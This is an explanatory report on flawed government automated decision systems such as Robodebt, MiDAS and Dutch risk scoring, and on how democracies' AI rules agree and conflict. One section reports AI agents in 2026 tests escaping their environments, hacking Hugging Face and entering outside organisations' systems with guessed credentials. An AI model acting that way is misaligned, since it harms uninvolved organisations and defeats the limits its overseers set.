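Even with an investigator, more than four findings in ten were wrong. Interim figures in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explain much of this. In 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement, the agency had spread a claimant's wages evenly over a whole quarter. If a woman earned $6,000 in January and February, then lost her job and claimed benefits in March, this method assigned her about $460 for each of the 13 weeks, so she seemed to have hidden wages in March. An investigator who relied on the same average would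 make the same mistake. Avoiding it required weekly figures from the employer, which the agency said were often difficult to get.

The right most at stake was the right to a fair procedure. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, but lawyers noticed how many accusations failed.

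The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and a new law required a person to verify each one. That law would not have prevented the averaging. The state refunded more than $20.8 million. The Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) let claimants seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights. A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

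### Robodebt

Australia's federal government used a similar shortcut on a larger scale. From 2015, its Robodebt scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the income she had reported each fortnight while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 between July and December and claimed benefits from January to June would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Unless she could disprove this, often with payslips that were years old, the government demanded money back.

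The royal commission on the Robodebt scheme found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during its online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The scheme violated their entitlement to benefits and reversed the burden of proof. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

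Members of the administrative appeals tribunal discovered early that income averaging was faulty. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that they rejected the method in numerous cases, but that the scheme continued until 2019. A claimant who won had her debt corrected, but the department kept using the method for everyone else. The tribunal did not routinely publish these first-instance decisions, so other claimants could hardly learn from them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the important ones and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

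The scheme ended after a Federal Court case in November 2019, in which the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, and people who chose an individual assessment will not be paid before mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

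### Would an AI law have caught Robodebt?

Most AI laws would probably not have applied to Robodebt, because it only followed fixed rules and so would not meet the OECD's definition of AI. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, says it was "not technically an AI system". The AI Act's duties on oversight and impact assessment would therefore not have covered it. Article 22 of the GDPR and Canada's directive would fit better, because they cover automated decisions whatever the technology. Kate Chaney, an independent Australian MP, argues in The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* (2026) that the same rules should apply to simple automation and AI.

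A wider definition would not have been enough, because social security law already prohibited what the government did and officials had been warned. If a new statute had only required an official to confirm each debt, the official might have checked the division and approved the debt, much as Michigan's investigators did. Publishing the calculation would have been more useful, since any welfare lawyer could have seen what was wrong with it.

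The royal commission recommended that the government make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts and consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. According to Chaney, the government had held a consultation by April 2026 but not introduced a general legal framework.

### Assessors who cannot change the result

Another Australian system began to raise the same problems in November 2025. An assessor visits an older person who needs help at home and enters their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. Algorithms then determine the person's level of funding and place in the queue. Assessors used to be able to override the result, but the government removed this power under the new aged care law. At a hearing reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Senator David Pocock questioned what the assessors were now for. According to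 Chaney, asking for a review doesn't lead to a human decision either, because the reviewer can only order a new assessment, which the same system then processes.

The government argues that funding is limited and that a standard method distributes it consistently. This is a fair point, since two assessors may judge the same need differently. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the department had not followed the royal commission's recommendations on explanations, review and auditing.

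The department replied that it had run 22,000 live trials in 2023, but the Ombudsman said they involved earlier versions of the tool. The investigation did not establish how often the algorithm is wrong. Aged Care Guide lists 224 reviews that confirmed or changed a result, and 132 of them changed it. As with appeals against American health insurers, that share can't be applied to people whose results weren't reviewed.

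The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to replace clinically inappropriate results. The department only "noted" the recommendation and plans a narrower review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027. In November, a Senate committee also called for a power to override results, as Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*.

### Dutch risk scores and the Polish profiles

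From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to select childcare benefit applications for checks. Officials had the power to investigate and reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, but the system didn't show why it had selected them. One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores, according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes this as racial profiling built into the design.

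The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model was one of several causes. Some cases began with human investigations of childcare agencies, and officials read the law so strictly that a small mistake could cost a family a whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

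Parents, their lawyers, journalists and two members of parliament exposed the scandal. The data protection authority found unlawful discrimination in 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. It promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, with more for larger losses.

Courts acted sooner against SyRI, which combined data from several Dutch agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Analysts checked the results before passing them on for investigation. Seven parties brought the case, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* (2020). In February 2020, The Hague District Court held that the legislation violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court accepted that the state needed to fight fraud, but found no fair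 balance between that aim and the intrusion. The lack of transparency was an important factor in the ruling, as OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* explains. The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk asked scripted questions and entered the answers, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. HIIG reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, and that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* found that the system cut many people off from employment programmes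 and gave them no right of appeal.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, collected statistics from 100 job centres and called for a right of appeal. Poland's human rights commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that the rules on collecting the data belonged in a statute rather than a ministerial regulation. That argument decided the case, although people had lost help with finding work. The government abandoned profiling in 2019.

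### Amsterdam's abandoned model

Amsterdam knew about these scandals when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city wanted to use the model to select welfare applications for investigation, because more than half of the existing investigations found nothing wrong. The model used 15 facts about each applicant and left out gender, nationality and age. The city assessed the model's effects on data protection and human rights, and hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine it.

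Amsterdam also planned thorough human oversight. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national algorithm register, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed an investigation, another would investigate, and a third would decide. The city trained staff to avoid automation bias.

The Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop some variables but still opposed the project. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

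The city then tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

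The model looks biased against foreigners in the top row and against Dutch citizens in the bottom row. When two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, it is generally impossible to make every measure of bias equal for both at once. The city chose the measure in the top row because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. After it gave some training cases more weight and others less, most of the gap by nationality disappeared.

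In a 2023 pilot with nearly 1,600 real applications, the model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding problems. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, which had cost about €535,000.

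The testing worked. The city measured errors by group, compared the results with its goals and stopped before the model went into routine use. The written assessments and expert consultations seem to deserve less credit, since the project had passed them all. The city had also gone ahead despite opposition from the people who depended on benefits, and city council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

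The result for applicants was also mixed. Some applicants in the pilot faced real investigations because of a faulty model. Amsterdam then went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its own analysis had found their choices biased against women and Dutch nationals. By June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on those biases.

### Who found the faults

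| System | Part played by staff | Right most at stake | Who exposed the problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | None in most cases | Fair procedure | Lawyers, claimants, state auditor | Refunds, settlement, human verification |
| Robodebt | None in calculating debts online | Social security | Claimants, tribunal members, lawyers | Scheme ended; refunds and compensation |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Reviewed flagged files without reasons | Equal treatment | Parents, lawyers, journalists, members of parliament | Government resigned; compensation |
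| SyRI | Checked results before investigation | Private life | Campaign groups and a court | System ended |
| Polish profiling | Entered answers; could hardly change the profile | Help with finding work | Campaigners, researchers, human rights commissioner | Profiling ended |
| Australian aged care | Enter answers; cannot override | Access to care | Older people, assessors, Ombudsman, senators | Reviews planned for 2027 |
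| Smart Check | Checked and investigated flagged files | Equal treatment | The city's own tests, after objections from benefit recipients | Pilot stopped |

Courts, lawyers, journalists, auditors and affected people exposed most of the faults in these systems, and the officials who handled the files rarely did. But a list of scandals makes these officials look less effective than they are, because when one of them rejects a wrong score and a family keeps its income, there is no scandal to report.

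There is some evidence that staff can oversee such systems well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report of child neglect. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. The workers had the caller's account and the family's records, and they were allowed to disagree with the score. Michigan's investigators, by contrast, often lacked the weekly wage data they needed, and Australia's aged care assessors lack the power to disagree with the system's result.

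Staff also noticed problems that their managers did not act on. Public servants were among those who warned about Robodebt, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, and the royal commission recommended better ways for frontline employees to report problems. But staff could not detect every problem from individual files. Finding the bias in Amsterdam required statistics, and lawyers could see the pattern in Michigan because they had many clients.

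External oversight was slow and sometimes failed. Robodebt continued through several inquiries by oversight agencies, and the Dutch administrative court upheld the harsh treatment of parents for years. The most promising remedy is to use individual cases to correct the system behind them. When a claimant wins an appeal because of how the software calculated her income, the agency could be required to suspend that calculation and search for everyone else it affected. Decisions by Australia's tribunal had given the agency reason to do this long before the Federal Court case.

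## Where democracies agree and where they conflict

Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands all have elections, a free press and independent courts, yet the government of each used software that wrongly accused thousands of people. If democracies make the same mistakes, it seems natural for them to share rules to prevent them. Some officials and campaigners argue that democracies already share a framework for AI, made up of human oversight, fundamental rights and democratic values.

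The argument for a common basis has four premises: democracies use the same words in their AI rules, they mean the same things by them, those words impose binding duties on somebody, and the duties are compatible. Duties are compatible if a company that complies in one democracy can comply in another without starting again. If democracies share only the wording, their governments can still learn from each other, but this does not help a rejected job applicant.

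### The same words

Most democracies use the same words. The OECD's wording recurs in the Council of Europe's treaty, and Korea's statute, India's guidelines and the American memo for federal agencies all call for some form of human oversight. Legislatures can use the shared wording as a starting point, and courts can look at how judges in other countries have read similar phrases.

National AI strategies show what governments prioritise when they write their own policy. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 countries and territories for nationwide strategies devoted solely to AI. They found strategies in 95 of them and analysed the 74 that were public and in English, along with three regional strategies. They listed the goals, approaches and principles they found in a first reading, then reread every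 strategy and recorded which of these it included.

| What the strategy contains | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Respect for human dignity | Fewer than 35 |
| Diversity and inclusion | Fewer than 35 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

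Technical principles such as explainability and reliability became more common after 2020, while coverage of principles about human values remained inconsistent. The strongest agreement is on economic matters. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts ethical language without committing to put it into practice. Fewer than 30 strategies focus on legislation and regulation, which is consistent with their concern.

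The figure of 23 probably understates support for human rights. The "ethical use" category often includes privacy, which is a human right, and a government may cover rights in its constitution or a separate statute instead. The method also gives a passing mention the same weight as a chapter. Trends over time are less certain than the totals, because 18 of the strategies date from 2019 and only three from 2017.

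The study also covers states of every kind, including Egypt, so it can't show whether democracies agree more with each other than with other states. Its comparison within the EU comes closer to answering that. Member states and the European Commission agree on economic aims and regulation, but the Commission puts more emphasis on diversity and inclusion than most member states do. If priorities differ this much within a bloc that shares a charter of rights and an AI Act, they are likely to differ more between the EU, Japan and the United States.

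### The same meaning

Officials in Seoul, Madrid and Washington would probably agree that oversight, at its core, means a competent person watches the system and can correct it. Democracies also share a list of rights. The EU countries, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the United States have all ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy, a fair trial and equality before the law.

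Democracies differ on who must oversee an AI system and what the overseer must be able to do. The AI Act requires overseers who can override a system. A regulator's yearly audit might satisfy the Council of Europe's treaty, and under the draft SAFE AI Act, the overseer would be an engineer at an AI company.

Democracies that agree on a list of rights can still rank them differently. Brazil bans campaign deepfakes to protect elections, while American judges have struck down milder laws on free speech grounds. Such conflicts are less common in welfare and hiring, where oversight, equal treatment and fair procedure usually support the same rules. Human oversight and fundamental rights are therefore a more convincing common basis for regulating AI in those areas than in political speech.

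### Binding force

The claim that democracies share a common framework is weakest on whether the rules are legally binding and enforceable. The Council of Europe's treaty is not in force, the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, Korea has suspended its fines, and the American memo does not give anyone a right to sue.

Older data protection, equality and constitutional laws show that democracies can enforce rights against people who use software. These laws led to the Dutch fine against Uber, the end of SyRI and the settlement in Michigan. But they differ from country to country, and governments didn't write most of them with AI in mind, so they don't amount to a common set of AI rules.

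Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce one important part of the AI Act by demanding access to the most capable models from their developers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### One hiring tool in four markets

Suppose a company in Toronto sells private employers a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and rejects those below 60 without anyone reading them. The table shows the main duties that apply to the company and its customers because the tool is automated.

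| Place | Oversight | Assessment before use | Review for the applicant | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Vendor must design for it; employer must assign competent people | Data protection assessment if the risk is high; no fundamental rights assessment for private employers | Human intervention after a solely automated rejection | Oversight: 2 December 2027; data protection: 2018 |
| South Korea | Vendor must have people supervise the tool; employer may count as a mere user | Vendor must make an effort to assess effects on rights | Explanation of a fully automated decision, or a right to refuse it, with exceptions | Oversight: January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year; review: 2024 |
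| Canada, federal law | None | None | None | None |
| Quebec | None | Privacy assessment | A chance to put one's case to an employee who can review the decision | 2023 |
| United States, federal law | None | None | None | None |
| California | None, but real human involvement takes a decision outside the rules | Risk assessment | Opt-out or appeal, with an exception for some hiring tools | January 2027; assessments of older uses by the end of 2027 |
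| New York City | None | Independent bias audit every year | Notice, and a chance to ask for another process | 2023 |

Discrimination law applies in all four markets, even where "None" appears, so a woman in Ohio can sue if the tool rejects her because of her sex. But she would have to discover the discrimination herself, and no federal law requires a person to read her application. Since January 2026, Ontario has required larger employers to disclose in job advertisements if they use AI to screen applicants, but this requirement doesn't give applicants a review.

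No law in the table forbids what another requires, so the Toronto company could build an override function, keep logs, write clear explanations and sell the same product everywhere. This is the best argument that the duties are compatible. Large vendors often prefer a single product to maintaining several versions, which is one way strict European rules spread.

However, the vendor can export only the software. An employer in Texas would get the override button, but no Texas or federal law would require the employer to train someone to use it or give that person time to read applications. The experiments on oversight suggest that the reviewer's skill, information and time matter at least as much as the button.

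Audit evidence from one jurisdiction is also hard to reuse in another. New York City's audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The city requires a summary of the results but sets no minimum ratio, although an old federal rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. A French employer often has no data on applicants' ethnicity. EU law allows companies to process such data only under strict conditions, so the vendor would need another way to check for ethnic bias in Lyon.

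In December 2026, Korea requires people to supervise the hiring tool, but the EU does not yet, even though its rule is far more detailed.

### National security and the dispute over Claude

Nearly all the instruments make exceptions for national security and for research, but they draw the lines in different places.

| Instrument | Security and defence | Research and testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Exempts work done before a system or model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions |
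| Council of Europe treaty | Lets states exempt activities that protect national security; leaves out national defence | Exempts work on systems not yet available, unless the tests could interfere with rights |
| US memo M-25-21 | Leaves out AI inside national security systems | Exempts small, short pilots that the agency's chief AI officer certifies |

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army and a police force use the same face recognition software, the police remain subject to the Act. Governments have reasons for these exceptions. An intelligence service can't publish how it selects targets, and EU treaties leave national security to the member states. But the exceptions remove AI-specific safeguards from some of the uses that could harm people most.

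Developers can try to fill this gap by contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The talks failed, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The designations restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in their Pentagon work.

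Both Anthropic and the Pentagon can appeal to human oversight. Anthropic can argue that a limit on fully autonomous weapons keeps a person in decisions to kill, and that "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit where the law is old. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records from data brokers and use a model to build profiles of millions of people, which no legislator had considered when the purchases became legal. The Pentagon can argue that voters can remove a president but not a company's directors, and that if every supplier set its own conditions, private firms would decide how a democracy may defend itself.

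President Trump adopted the Pentagon's view as general policy on 5 June. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system their missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

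NSPM-11 also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is close to the European idea of oversight. The memo bans unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor free speech, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The version in force when Trump signed the memo required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is not the same as requiring a person to approve each strike.

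The memo's safeguards depend almost entirely on the executive supervising itself. The memo provides for a classified annex and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that the memo pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. People can still sue under the Constitution and existing statutes, but people under secret surveillance rarely know they have a case.

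The courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California called one of them "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge found it an unconstitutional response to the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

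Both rulings can stand because they rest on different statutes. The statute in the California case concerns adversaries who might sabotage or infiltrate government systems, while the one in the Washington case doesn't require a bad motive, according to 杨, in *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫* ("Anthropic suffers setback in suit against Trump administration"). The Washington majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. CCIA, an industry association, fears in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this widens the label and leaves other contractors uncertain. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed several pro-executive rulings since 2018.

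European law on a vendor's control is nearly the opposite. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after the sale and, if the system breaks the rules, correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Act exempts purely military systems, so the two approaches don't directly conflict. But a company that sells similar software to a European police force and to the Pentagon would have to keep the ability to disable the police version while having no such ability over the Pentagon's.

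### When a test reaches the outside world

The research exemptions caused less controversy until AI agents left their test environments in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had used guessed credentials to enter the systems of three companies during a security test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

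A test environment is a form of human oversight set up in advance. Researchers decide what the agent may access, then let it act without approving each step. In these cases the limits failed, and the organisations harmed had no part in the tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. Among other things, the Commission has asked leading developers whether their models run in environments that the models can't break out of.

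By early December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act has a broad exemption for testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers have argued that it protects both companies. Tanner and colleagues mention that the OpenAI case involved prerelease models, which supports that reading. But the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development as well as their use, and this duty would have little effect on development risks if it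 began only at release.

The exception for real-world tests may not help the Commission much. Under the Act, such tests are planned trials of a system's intended purpose, and nobody planned for the agent to attack Hugging Face. The Commission could overcome the exemption more easily if the model was already on the market when the company tested it.

An AI agent that copies a company's customer data could violate those customers' privacy. The Council of Europe treaty's narrower exemption would therefore suit such cases better if the treaty were in force.

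### Competition and Pax Silica

Most of the national strategies that Faveri and Bhasin analysed aim to make their country a leader in AI. This shared goal puts governments in competition, since most of them can't achieve it. It also makes any legal duty look like a disadvantage if rival countries don't impose it, which helps explain why the EU delayed its rules and Korea suspended its fines.

Allies also compete over access. In *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian*, Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina write that after the American order against Anthropic's models in June, Western governments realised that Washington could cut them off at a moment's notice. Their shared commitment to democratic values gave them no special access. If a hospital in Lyon or an agency in Ottawa relied on such a model, losing access would have much the same effect whether an ally or an unfriendly government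 was responsible.

The main American-led coalition on AI focuses on supply chains. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, with a declaration that isn't legally binding, to secure supplies of semiconductors, rare earths and AI technology. After a second summit in June 2026, it had 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. The signatories also include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which signed in January, and Kazakhstan, which joined at the June summit, none of which is a democracy.

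The coalition's membership suits its purpose, because chip factories need minerals, energy and money, whichever countries supply them. One of the coalition's first projects is a platform to speed up shipments of semiconductors and critical minerals, beginning with Panama's ports and customs. A Gulf state can contribute capital and data centres without allowing people to contest automated decisions.

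Tanner and colleagues report that several experts at a July meeting questioned what Pax Silica offers, because it has no public framework or roadmap. Many of its members mainly want assurances of continued access to American models. The coalition could still affect rights indirectly, because a government that depends on the United States for chips and models may hesitate to impose oversight duties that American companies dislike. There is no clear evidence yet that Pax Silica has had this effect.

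### Alliance, recognition or no division at all

Some people call for a closer alliance of democracies based on rights. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, argued in 2020 that democracies should form a coalition to set rules for technology companies. Members could agree, for example, to buy welfare software only from vendors that let officials override it and courts inspect it. Governments are large customers, so this might work without a new treaty.

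An alliance of democracies that insisted on the EU's AI rules would probably lose the United States, where most of the leading developers are. One that accepted the American position would require little of its members. Either alliance would also leave out many poorer countries, whose citizens use the same products.

Mutual recognition requires less change, because each country keeps its own law but accepts some of the other's tests and certificates. The AI Act already lets the EU authorise assessment bodies in countries with which it has an agreement. This could save a medical device manufacturer from paying for two assessments of the same product. Mutual recognition would help little with the hiring tool, because the EU doesn't require an outside assessment of it and American and Canadian federal law contain no matching duty for the EU to recognise.

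Data protection shows how recognition can work and how it can fail. The EU treats the laws of Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom as adequate, so companies can send personal data there without extra safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two such arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data and Europeans had too little redress. Companies' compliance with those arrangements could not make up for the government's powers. A third arrangement survived its first court challenge in 2025.

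Others reject the division into democracies and the rest. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, distinguishes a rights-based model in the EU, a market-driven one in the United States and a state-centric one in China, and proposes a hybrid that draws on all three. In the study's documents, which end in 2024, the United States appears especially interested in international cooperation. That would be hard to conclude from the White House's statements in 2026.

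Chinese law is a better argument against the division. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and refuse one made solely by automated means. On paper, a job applicant in Shanghai has a stronger right than one in Ohio. Some experts quoted by Tanner and colleagues also fear that Pax Silica and China's planned World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries have signed up to, will split the discussion into two blocs. That would make it harder to cooperate on dangerous incidents, even though an escaped agent can attack computers in either bloc.

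Defenders of the division can reply that the text of a right matters less than whether people can use it against their own government. A Dutch court ended SyRI after campaign groups sued, and the government accepted the ruling. Chinese courts are not independent of the ruling party, so a similar case against a security programme in Shanghai would have almost no chance. But democracies also differ from each other by this test, and sometimes one agency differs from the next. A Dutch benefit claimant can sue the government over a secret risk model, while an American can't sue under either of the White House's AI memos.
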